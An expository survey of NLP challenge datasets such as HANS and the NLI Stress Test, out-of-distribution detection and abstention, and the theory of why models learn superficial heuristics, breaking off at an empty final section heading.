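# Challenge datasets, deployment risk and the case for abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs in language processing

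## The argument for abstaining and the terms it uses

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding what one sentence implies about the truth of another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. For example, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", because the judge paid the actor. A model that only checks whether every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise will still label the pair entailment.

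McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, set this pair beside another with the roles reversed: "The judge was paid by the actor", followed by the same hypothesis. Now entailment is correct, and the word check arrives at it too. If a test contains only pairs of that helpful kind, a model that has learned the English passive and a model that compares word lists get the same score. (Whether the judge-pays-actor pair should count as neutral or as contradiction is debatable, because the actor might also have paid the judge on some other occasion. McCoy and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring only entailment against non-entailment.)

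The word check is a superficial heuristic, meaning a rule that gives right answers on most training examples but is not the rule the task calls for. Models can also go wrong because they lack a skill the task needs. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, wrote pairs that require very simple arithmetic. For example, if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, it follows that he has less than 750. A model that cannot compare the two numbers has no sound way to reach that answer. It is rarely possible to tell from a wrong label alone whether a heuristic or a missing skill produced it. Another of their pairs is "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". A model that answers entailment may not understand opposites, or it may understand them and count shared words anyway.

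A challenge dataset is a test set that researchers build to expose one suspected weakness of this kind, not to resemble ordinary inputs. Most test sets in language processing are drawn from natural text, so rare constructions hardly appear in them. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) recounts that evaluators of machine translation were already writing special test suites around 1990, and that the practice revived with neural networks. Some researchers write the examples by hand. Others fill templates from word lists or alter existing examples without changing the correct label. Naik and colleagues, for instance, appended "and true is true" to hypotheses. This tautology does not affect whether a hypothesis is true, but it usually lowers the proportion of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

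Naik and colleagues borrowed the idea of a stress test from engineering, where testers push a system "beyond normal operational capacity". This method is useful for finding faults, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they will matter, because a score on a challenge dataset measures only the error rate on inputs of the chosen kind, not how many such inputs users will send.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

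Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, treat challenge datasets as one type of out-of-distribution (OOD) text. They regard the training data, a set of inputs *x* with labels *y*, as samples from a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*). A new input is in-distribution if it is also sampled from *p*, and OOD if it is not. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to summarise news articles that then receives a cooking recipe.

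Arora and colleagues classify out-of-distribution inputs by which features have changed. A background shift changes features that do not affect the label. For example, when a classifier trained on film reviews is given book reviews, "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise, but "book" replaces "movie". A semantic shift changes features that determine the label, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers.

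This definition doesn't refer to difficulty. A warm book review is OOD for the film classifier but probably easy for it. It is less clear whether the pair about the actor and the judge is OOD. A dataset of thousands of template sentences clearly has a different distribution from ordinary NLI data, but a single pair from it could appear in an ordinary training set, and McCoy and colleagues found some pairs that break the word-overlap rule in the training set they used. "OOD" therefore describes where an input came from, but anyone trying to recognise OOD inputs during deployment can only use the text.

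For current models, it is also less obvious which data should define the reference distribution. Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text (pretraining) and often train it further on examples of a particular task (fine-tuning). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) therefore classifies shifts by whether the test data differ from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, or both. Arora and colleagues used the fine-tuning examples as their reference, but a general-purpose assistant that handles letters, code and legal questions has no equally natural reference set.

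### Confidence, thresholds and AUROC

A program recognises OOD inputs by computing a score for each input and comparing it with a threshold, a cut-off the developer fixes in advance. The score and threshold together make a detector. The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. If an NLI model gives the actor pair 97% for entailment, 2% for neutral and 1% for contradiction, its confidence is 97%. With a threshold of 80%, the detector accepts this answer even though it is wrong. Another common score is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A model that gives each successive word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20 on that text, and higher values mean less expected wording.

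Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector catches against the share of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake, at every threshold. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) interpret the area more simply as the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a random ordinary input.

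Four inputs are enough to show how AUROC is calculated. Suppose two in-distribution inputs have confidences of 95% and 60%, two OOD inputs have 70% and 40%, and low confidence is the sign of being OOD. Comparing each OOD input with each in-distribution one gives four comparisons. The OOD input at 40% is below both in-distribution inputs, so both of its comparisons are correct. The one at 70% is below 95% but above 60%, so one is correct and one is wrong. Three correct out of four gives an AUROC of 75%. If the actor pair, at 97%, replaces the OOD input at 70%, it is above both in-distribution inputs. Only two of the four comparisons are then correct, and the AUROC drops to 50%, the value for guessing. An AUROC below 50% is also possible, and means that the detector usually ranks OOD inputs as more ordinary than in-distribution ones.

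AUROC does not account for the choice of threshold. In the original four-input case, flagging everything below 50% confidence catches one OOD input and raises no false alarm, while flagging everything below 75% catches both and also flags an ordinary input. AUROC also does not account for how rare OOD inputs are, a limitation that Hendrycks and Gimpel point out. Suppose one input in a hundred is OOD, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest, rates that look respectable. Among 10,000 inputs, it flags 90 of the 100 OOD ones and 990 of the 9,900 others, so eleven in twelve flags are false alarms.

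### Abstaining

To abstain is to withhold an answer and, usually, to pass the input to a person or another system. A classifier abstains by returning no label. The boundary is less clear for chatbots. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts "I don't know" as full abstention and a hedged half-answer as partial abstention. It also distinguishes three grounds for abstaining: the question may be one that nobody could answer, the model may be too likely to get it wrong, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy.

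Much recent testing of large language models uses questions without a proper answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes questions with false premises, missing details and unknown answers. The actor pair is different because it has a definite answer that a child could give, so the only reason to abstain is that this particular model is likely to get it wrong.

That reason points to a selector, a slightly different tool from a detector. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, describe a model that gives its answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold. A score and threshold used this way form a selector. A selector predicts errors, whatever the origin of the input, while a detector identifies that origin. The two are easy to confuse because the same number, such as the model's confidence, can be used for both.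 Kamath and colleagues consider it "too conservative" to abstain on everything a detector flags, since models answer a fair share of OOD questions correctly.

After abstaining, a system can ask a person, gather more information or fall back on a cautious course of action. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggests all three, but notes that some situations leave no time to ask. The system can also hand the input to a slower or more specialised one. The best option depends on the input. A system may be able to handle the request for meal vouchers once the customer explains what went wrong with the flight. Asking for more detail about the actor and the judge would be pointless, because the two sentences already contain everything a competent reader needs.

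### Four claims

The case for abstaining on challenge inputs takes up two sentences in the paper by Arora and colleagues. They observe that challenge datasets target either superficial heuristics or deficiencies such as weak numerical reasoning, and that this creates significant challenges for deployed models. Then they conclude: "It is therefore desirable to abstain on detected OOD examples." For the conclusion to follow, four things have to be true:

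1. Models fail on challenge inputs, and do so because of superficial heuristics or missing skills.
2. Inputs with the same troublesome features reach deployed systems.
3. A detector can recognise those inputs when they arrive.
4. On the inputs that the detector flags, withholding the answer costs less than giving it.

Scores on challenge datasets can show that models fail, but they are weaker evidence of why, as the Cinderella pair illustrates. Learning theory can explain why training would favour a shortcut, and experiments that change one feature of the data while holding the rest fixed can test whether the model uses it. The cause matters in practice because a model that follows a heuristic may be most confident on the inputs where the heuristic gives the wrong answer. A detector that relies on low confidence would then miss those inputs.

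Only observation of systems in use can show how often such inputs arrive. On the danger to deployed models, Arora and colleagues cite *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a testing method called CheckList. Testers write many short examples from templates, such as "I didn't love the food", or make a change that should not affect the result, such as swapping one place name for another in a customer's tweet to an airline. Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial sentiment analysis services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which judge whether a text is favourable. Because the testers had composed or altered the inputs, the results show what a deployed model does with a given sentence, but not how often such sentences arrive. It is easy to believe without seeing server logs that customers write "I didn't love the food", but not that they write "and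 true is true".

Whether a detector can recognise challenge inputs has to be tested on those inputs, as Arora and colleagues went on to do. Success in detecting recipes among news articles would not show that it can. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also raise an objection in principle in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, and may label an aeroplane "cat" with high confidence. On their account, the usual scores measure uncertainty between known labels or distance from familiar features, and neither is the same as being OOD.

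Comparing abstaining with answering draws on the theory of abstention and on experiments in which models withhold answers. The comparison depends on how often the model would have been wrong on the flagged inputs, how much harm an error does, and the disadvantages of the fallback. Arora and colleagues give the example of medicine, where a faulty recommendation may hurt a patient. Their conclusion covers only "detected" examples, which include ordinary inputs the detector flagged by mistake and exclude every challenge input it missed. If it missed nearly all the challenge inputs, abstaining on detected examples might still be sensible, but it would offer almost no protection against the failures that motivated the argument.

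### Adapting the model instead

The main alternative to abstaining is domain adaptation, which changes the model to perform well on the new kind of input. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation may be better when the shift is mainly in background features. They favour detection for safety-critical uses, partly because adaptation usually requires data from the new domain and a detector is meant to work without it.

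That requirement has become lighter over time. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (Ramponi and Plank, 2020) surveys methods that need text from the new domain but no labels for it. *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model while it is in use, updating it on incoming unlabelled inputs to lower their perplexity and concentrating on those with the highest perplexity. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates methods that prepare a model during its original training for later adaptation from methods that work on any finished model, and warns that the latter can depend on unreliable training signals. Adaptation can also do damage. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) addresses the problem that further training on raw domain text weakens a chatbot's ability to follow instructions.

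Adaptation without labels might not help much with the actor and the judge. The correct relation between sentences and labels is the same in the challenge dataset as in the training data, but the two datasets differ in how often the word-overlap rule agrees with it. Training on more unlabelled sentences about actors and judges would make them less unusual for the model, but would not provide direct evidence that the rule is wrong. Labelled counterexamples could provide that evidence, but the developer would first need to know which rule the model has learned.

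## Theory: why training produces heuristics and leaves skills unlearned

Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce its average error on the training examples. For classifiers, the usual measure of error is cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *q* when the model gives the correct label a probability of *q*. The loss is about 0.1 when *q* is 90% and 2.3 when *q* is 10%. The average loss depends on how often the model is wrong and how confidently, but not on how it arrived at its answers. A rule that fails only on a rare kind of input adds very little to the average, however basic the failure would look to a person.

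### How little the right rule earns

MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference) is a standard training set of 392,702 crowdsourced sentence pairs. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy and colleagues counted the pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Of these, 2,158 are labeled entailment, as the word-overlap heuristic predicts, and 261 are not. The heuristic is therefore right on 89% of these 2,419 pairs.

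A model whose only input is whether the overlap is complete must give all 2,419 pairs the same probability *p* of entailment. Cross-entropy training raises the model's entailment score in proportion to 1 − *p* for each pair labelled entailment, and lowers it in proportion to *p* for each of the others. These changes cancel when 2,158 × (1 − *p*) = 261 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.89. The model is then 89% confident on every pair, including the 261 it gets wrong, so they would all pass the 80% threshold from the earlier example.

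The average loss on these pairs is 0.34 if neutral and contradiction count as one label. The pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so they add about 0.002 to the average loss over the whole training set. Perfect knowledge of English grammar could therefore reduce that average by at most about 0.002 through these pairs. For comparison, a model that guesses evenly among the three labels has an average loss of 1.1.

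A second heuristic can remove much of this small reward. In 133 of the 261 contradicting pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by answering contradiction whenever this pattern appears. If this rule causes no errors elsewhere, 128 pairs remain, or one training example in about 3,070, and the possible saving falls to roughly 0.0013. One of the remaining pairs has the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". A large network could also memorise the 128 exceptions individually.

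This calculation measures only the reward for giving up the heuristic where it applies. It probably understates the reward for learning grammar, because who did what to whom also matters in pairs whose words overlap only partly. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that other crowdsourced NLI data would be similarly lopsided, because counterexamples are scarce in MNLI even though it covers several genres.

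### Many rules with the same score

An ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal the problem. The MNLI development set, which researchers use for testing, has 9,815 pairs. If counterexamples are as rare there as in the training data, the set contains about three that neither heuristic explains.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by how well they generalize. Some rules fit only the training data. Others, called shortcuts, also work on new data from the same distribution but fail when the distribution changes. Only some of the rules that fit the training data work in all these cases. In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and position all gave the right answer,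 and the network used position. When the researchers moved the objects, its accuracy fell to chance.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the choice among such rules to the architecture, the training data, the loss and the optimisation procedure. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in an image, could not have used the position rule. The loss matters because cross-entropy approaches zero once any rule gives confident correct answers, which leaves almost no gradient for learning another. This framework helps organise the possible causes but does little to explain a particular failure. If a shortcut is defined as any rule that fails on changed data, then saying that a model took a shortcut only restates the failure until someone identifies the rule.

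D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same error on held-out data. They contrast this with cases where relying on a bad feature improves a model's score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, and a model trained on the photographs may need to use the ink to get the best possible score. In an underspecified problem, a sound model can score just as well as an unsound one, but nothing in the training procedure favors the sound one.

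D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Suppose the observed growth rate is 0.2 per day. An infectious period of 2 days with β = 0.7 and one of 20 days with β = 0.25 both fit perfectly. In the standard model they use, the first epidemic peaks with about 5% of the population infected at once and the second with about 48%. More data from the same early weeks would not help to choose between them, so the forecast depends on where the fitting procedure happened to start.

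NLI models show the same pattern. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the pretrained language model BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the development set. On challenge pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the training objective has many equally attractive minima, so small random differences in training determine which one the network reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that supports this, which found that models relying on word overlap and models using syntax occupy separate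 basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

However, none of the 100 models scored above 4% on passive sentences like the one about the actor and the judge. If chance alone determined which rule a model learned, some of them should have done better. Something in the data or the training procedure led all of them to the same mistake.

### Why the simpler rule tends to win

One possible explanation is a preference for simple features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, use the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is a simple rule that fails only on polar bears, while shape is more complicated but almost always right. Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. One piece is enough if all positive examples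 lie above zero on some scale and all negative ones below, but the boundary needs four if the two classes alternate in five bands.

Shah and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a one-cut feature and a two-cut feature, ends up relying almost entirely on the one-cut feature, although either alone would be enough to separate the classes. The first steps of training suggest why. If the classes are labelled +1 and −1 and the one-cut feature equals the label, the average product of feature and label is 1, which pushes the weights strongly in a consistent direction. If the two-cut feature is 0 for one class and evenly split between −1 and +1 for the other, that average is 0. The two-cut feature therefore gives almost no direction in which to move the weights at first, even though it predicts the label perfectly.

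In experiments that went further than the theorem, their networks relied on a single simple feature even when 249 complex ones were available, and scrambling all the complex ones made no difference to the predictions. When the researchers removed the simple feature, networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, which shows they had the capacity. In another experiment, the simple feature was only 95% reliable, while each complex feature was fully reliable. The networks still used the simple one and reached only about 95% accuracy on new data from the same distribution. Minimising average error alone would have favoured the complex features, so the preference for the simple one must have come from how the networks learned.

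Shah and colleagues also conclude that a network that depends on one simple feature stays confident even when every other feature points to the opposite answer. They warn that methods for detecting distribution shift from a model's outputs may therefore fail.

It is harder to say how much of this applies to language, because the experiments used synthetic data and images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, explain that earlier work depended on such artificial data because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. They supply one, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Comparing word lists seems simpler than working out who paid whom, but there is no obvious way to count straight pieces for either. Pretraining complicates the comparison further, since a model may already represent subjects and objects before it sees its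 first NLI example.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why models use an unreliable feature even when the right one is simple and fully reliable. They study linear classifiers, for example ones that separate cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, and find two mechanisms.

The first depends on the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent tends towards the classifier that separates all the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more images by their shape takes larger weights, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. The weights can be smaller if the classifier relies on the background for most images and uses shape only as much as the few exceptions require. Let *r* be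 the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. If the background is coded as ±1 and the margin is 1, the weight on the background is at least 1 − 2√*r*. With *r* = 0.04, that is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then reduces an image's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an image with a margin of 1.

The second mechanism depends on training time. All examples start with about the same loss, so the first steps follow the average of label times feature. If a background agrees with the label in a share *p* of cases, its weight initially grows at a rate proportional to 2*p* − 1. At 89%, the reliability of the word-overlap heuristic, this is 0.78, compared with 1 for a perfect feature of the same size. Later steps can undo the error, but they are smaller because the loss has shrunk. The background's influence relative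 to shape fades as 1/ln *t*, where *t* is training time, so it only halves between a thousand units of time and a million.

To isolate this effect in real networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the images that fitted the correlation until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copying leaves the geometry unchanged, but the networks came to depend more on the unreliable feature. The theorems cover only linear classifiers, and the researchers conclude that no single mechanism accounts for all such failures. By analogy, one simple rule that fits 2,158 MNLI pairs, plus some memorised exceptions, may be easier to learn than a general treatment of syntax.

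### Skills that the data do not determine

Models learn heuristics even when the training data contain some evidence against them, whereas they may fail to learn a skill because the data contain no evidence to learn it from. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, surveyed research on the weaknesses of NLI models and report that models fail to acquire abilities their training sets did not explicitly require. They also caution that a systematic failure can come from the data or from the type of model, and that a test without matching training data cannot show which is responsible.

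*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Cases and colleagues, 2019) sets out when it is reasonable to expect a model to generalise. It describes a task as a tree of small operations, each taking the results of the ones below it. A training set is fair if a simple learner that knows the tree and memorises what each operation does with each input can learn the whole task perfectly from it. This is possible whenever the training examples show every operation acting on every input it can receive.

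Sentences of the form "if A, then B" or "if A, then not B" come in eight kinds, since A and B can each be true or false. Four well-chosen examples are enough to show "not" applied to both true and false, and "if … then" applied to all four combinations of truth values. The learner can then work out the other four. But if "not" had only appeared before false statements, the examples would fit both an operation that reverses truth values and one that always returns "true", so a wrong answer on "not true" would not show that the learner was poor.

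The pair about Tim's 350 pounds of cement raises the same issue. No training set can contain every pair of numbers, but one could contain every pair of digits. That would be enough for a learner that already compared numbers of equal length from left to right. Fairness in this sense always depends on the structure the learner has from the start. A learner without that structure could train on the same examples and still have many rules to choose from.

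Geiger and colleagues then built fair but difficult NLI data from an artificial language with words such as "every", "some" and "not". They trained models on 500,000 examples and also supplied the correct relation for each matching pair of phrases. Four standard architectures scored between 47% and 54% on new examples, where guessing gives 33%, although one of them had reached 98% on the training set. Two models designed around the tree scored 80% and 90%. Larger networks made the same errors, which Geiger and colleagues attribute to the architecture, because most of the standard models compressed each sentence separately before comparing the two. These were small models without pretraining, so the result does not carry over directly to current systems, but it does show that sufficient data and a low training error do not guarantee that a model has learned the skill.

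The word-overlap failure may be a mixed case. McCoy and colleagues cite evidence that the version of BERT they tested could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. They infer that the model had the grammatical information, but that MNLI did not make clear how to apply it to entailment.

### Next-word prediction

Large language models are pretrained mainly to predict each next word from the words before it, so an argument about 261 sentence pairs does not apply to them directly. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training still affects a model's behavior when it is used for other tasks. They predict higher accuracy when the task is common, when the input is probable text and, above all, when the correct answer is probable text, even if the task has only one right answer.

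Decoding a cipher shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has only partly mastered the cipher, so that the letters favour the correct but unusual sentence over a familiar one by 4 to 1. If the familiar sentence is 100 times as frequent in the training text, the combined odds favour the wrong answer by 25 to 1. The same bias would help in most of pretraining, where the more frequent continuation is usually right.

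In 2023 tests, GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It also multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32 correctly, but failed with 7/5 and 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common online, while the second has no particular use. It is hard to separate a heuristic from a missing skill here, because the model may have learned the familiar conversion without learning the general operation.

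McCoy and colleagues found that the probability of the input affected models' accuracy less than the probability of the correct output did. This limits detectors that use only the input's perplexity. They can recognise unusual wording, but they may miss an ordinarily worded input whose correct answer is improbable.

Newer training methods weaken the premise of the argument. McCoy and colleagues set aside the later stage of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions, because they conjecture that the much longer pretraining stage matters more. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) proposes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, probably depend on reinforcement learning as well as on prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward for a good result. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a correct answer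 receives the same reward whether it is probable or improbable, which should reduce the bias towards familiar text.

Optimizing a model for reasoning need not remove the bias. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression*, tested OpenAI's early reasoning model o1. The model was substantially more accurate than earlier models on many of the tasks, but it was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. Rewards also bring back the original incentive in another form, because training maximises the average reward over a collection of problems, and a method that fails on one problem in 3,000 loses almost nothing. Neither the tutorial's proposal nor the results for o1 can establish how large the effect is in the models of 2026, so it has to be measured.

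### What experiment has to decide

Retraining with a new random seed should sometimes remove a failure caused by underspecification, whereas most runs should share a failure caused by a preference for simple features. This difference also affects detection. D'Amour and colleagues note that groups of separately trained models have been effective at recognising out-of-distribution inputs. Disagreement among the 100 BERT models might well flag sentences whose subject and object have been swapped, but nearly all the models give the same wrong answer on the passive sentences.

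Adding labelled counterexamples to the training data is another way to distinguish the causes. Training then penalises the heuristic, so a model that already has the necessary skill should improve on new examples, including ones built differently from those it was trained on. A model whose architecture cannot support the skill should improve only where it can memorise. Geiger and colleagues saw this in their standard models, which did well only when the training set was so repetitive that little generalisation was needed.

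A model's confidence is less useful for identifying the cause. A model that cannot compare 350 with 750 may still answer entailment with high confidence because the two sentences about cement share nearly all their words. That answer happens to be correct, but it would be wrong if the numbers were reversed, and the model could be just as confident.

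## Scores on challenge datasets

### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built a whole test set around pairs like the one about the actor and the judge. HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) covers three heuristics, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** the word check already described.
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
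- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

For each heuristic, the dataset uses five sentence templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. It contains 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all.

They also tried to rule out other reasons for a right or wrong answer. A model could reject "The book read the student" just because books do not read, so they chose nouns that make sense as the subject or object of their verbs. Some pairs depend on knowing that a verb like "believed" can introduce a clause. For these, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the pair needs.

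"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (2019) tested BERT, released the year before, and three older models, all trained on MNLI. BERT scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS pairs where the heuristics give the right answer, it scored 95% for the lexical overlap heuristic, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent. Where they give the wrong answer, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%. The older models scored between 1% and 11% on those pairs, where guessing would score 50%. BERT's average over all of HANS is 55%, which is close to chance, but the large gap between its scores on the two halves shows that it was not guessing.

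The results also varied within each heuristic. BERT scored 39% on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the subject and object were swapped. It may have reached 39% without much grasp of grammar, just by predicting entailment less often than the other models did for sentences with "and". On pairs with "and" where entailment was correct, BERT scored only 77%, while the other models scored 100%.

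People also found HANS harder than ordinary NLI data. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists averaged 97%. However, the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or non-entailment (77%), so the heuristics probably did not cause their mistakes.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT now scored 100% in every category. To check whether it had just memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some types of pair left out. BERT still went from 0% to 100% on swapped subjects and objects when it had seen no examples of them. But when the training data included only passives that do not entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on the ones that do, which it had previously got right every time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that it had replaced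 one superficial heuristic with another and learned to treat any passive premise as non-entailment.

The original failure is still easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) retrained BERT three times in the standard way, and the model averaged 10%, 1% and 5% on the three groups of non-entailed pairs. The best training method that discouraged shortcuts without harming accuracy on entailed pairs raised these scores to 55%, 19% and 35%, though the first score varied widely between runs.

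### The NLI Stress Test

While McCoy and colleagues started from a hypothesis about what models do, Naik and colleagues started from mistakes a model had made. They sorted 100 MNLI pairs that the best sentence-encoding model of 2017 had misclassified, and attributed 29 of the errors to word overlap, 13 to negation, 5 to antonyms and 4 to numbers. They found no obvious cause for 26. They then generated large tests for six kinds of difficulty and ran six models on them in 2018.

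| Test | What it contains | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI | Unaltered pairs | 64–74% |
| Antonyms | One word replaced by its opposite | 6–36% |
| Numerical reasoning | A changed quantity, or "more than" or "less than" | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
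| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48–64% |
| Spelling | One misspelled word in the hypothesis | 51–68% |

Naik and colleagues call the antonym and number tests competence tests because they require a skill. No model scored above 33% on the number test, which is what guessing would give. Of the errors that the best and worst models on this test shared, 78% were false answers of entailment. Most of the rest were entailed pairs containing "more than" or "less than", which the models labelled contradiction. Crowd workers had often used these phrases when writing contradictions for MNLI. The models seem to have relied on word cues without comparing the numbers, so the scores can't show whether they could have learned to compare them.

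The antonym test has the same problem as the Cinderella pair. Its intended answer is always contradiction, so a model that only counted shared words would score 0%. Naik and colleagues also compared the antonyms that both the best and the worst model got right with those that both got wrong. Of the antonyms both got right, 90% had appeared in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57% of those both got wrong. This suggests the models remembered particular opposites more than they understood opposition, although having seen a pair did not guarantee a correct answer.

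Adding "not" in the negation test led the models to give more false answers of neutral, instead of the expected increase in false contradictions. Naik and colleagues think the extra words mattered mainly because they reduced the overlap between the sentences.

Retraining helped less on the negation test than it had on HANS. When Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true" to copies of the training pairs, a simple recurrent network improved from 51% to 69%. With "green is not red" instead, the network scored 49%.

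### Edited reviews and contrast sets

A low score on the Stress Test might partly reflect how strange its sentences are. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, avoided this problem by paying crowd workers to edit real film reviews. The workers had to reverse each review's verdict without unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film, and raised the rating from three stars to eight.

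Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on 1,707 original reviews. A linear classifier scored 80% on new original reviews and 51% on edited ones, where guessing gives 50%. A recurrent network without pretraining dropped from 79% to 56%, but BERT dropped only from 87% to 82%. The linear classifier had learned to count "romantic" as favourable and "horror" as unfavourable, and editors had no reason to change such words. After training on both versions of the reviews, the recurrent network scored 82% on the originals and 92% on the edited ones.

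After training on 500,000 ordinary NLI pairs, BERT scored 90% on new ordinary pairs but 54% on pairs where an editor had changed the premise. This is partly because the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A model given only the hypotheses scored 69% on ordinary pairs, but 15% on the pairs with edited premises, where the same hypotheses had different labels.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained BERT to tell edited texts from originals. It classified 77% of reviews correctly, against 50% for guessing. For NLI pairs with edited premises it reached 65%, slightly below the 67% it would have got by labelling every pair as edited. These pairs therefore caused many errors even though a model trained on labelled examples of both kinds could not reliably distinguish them from originals. A detector trained only on ordinary data would have even less information to use.

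Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, usually the original dataset's creators, write the contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test item, most with a different right answer. For example, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events in an astronaut's career. The experts made these edits without checking which versions a model got wrong.

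They did this for ten datasets and tested a strong model of the time on each. BERT dropped from 94% to 84% on film reviews. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, dropped from 86% to 71% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets the original and every altered version right. RoBERTa's consistency on the yes-or-no questions was 59%. (Consistency depends on the size of the sets. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, gets all of a five-item set right only 59% of the time.)

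The most striking result was for a grammatical parser that scored 96% on a standard test. On sets of closely matched sentences, it attached the last phrase correctly in both versions for only 17% of the sets. For example, in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". A standard test contains too few closely matched sentences to expose this weakness.

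Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four datasets to check that the edited items were not simply harder for everyone. Their scores dropped by 0.4 to 6.8 points.

### Old failures and new models

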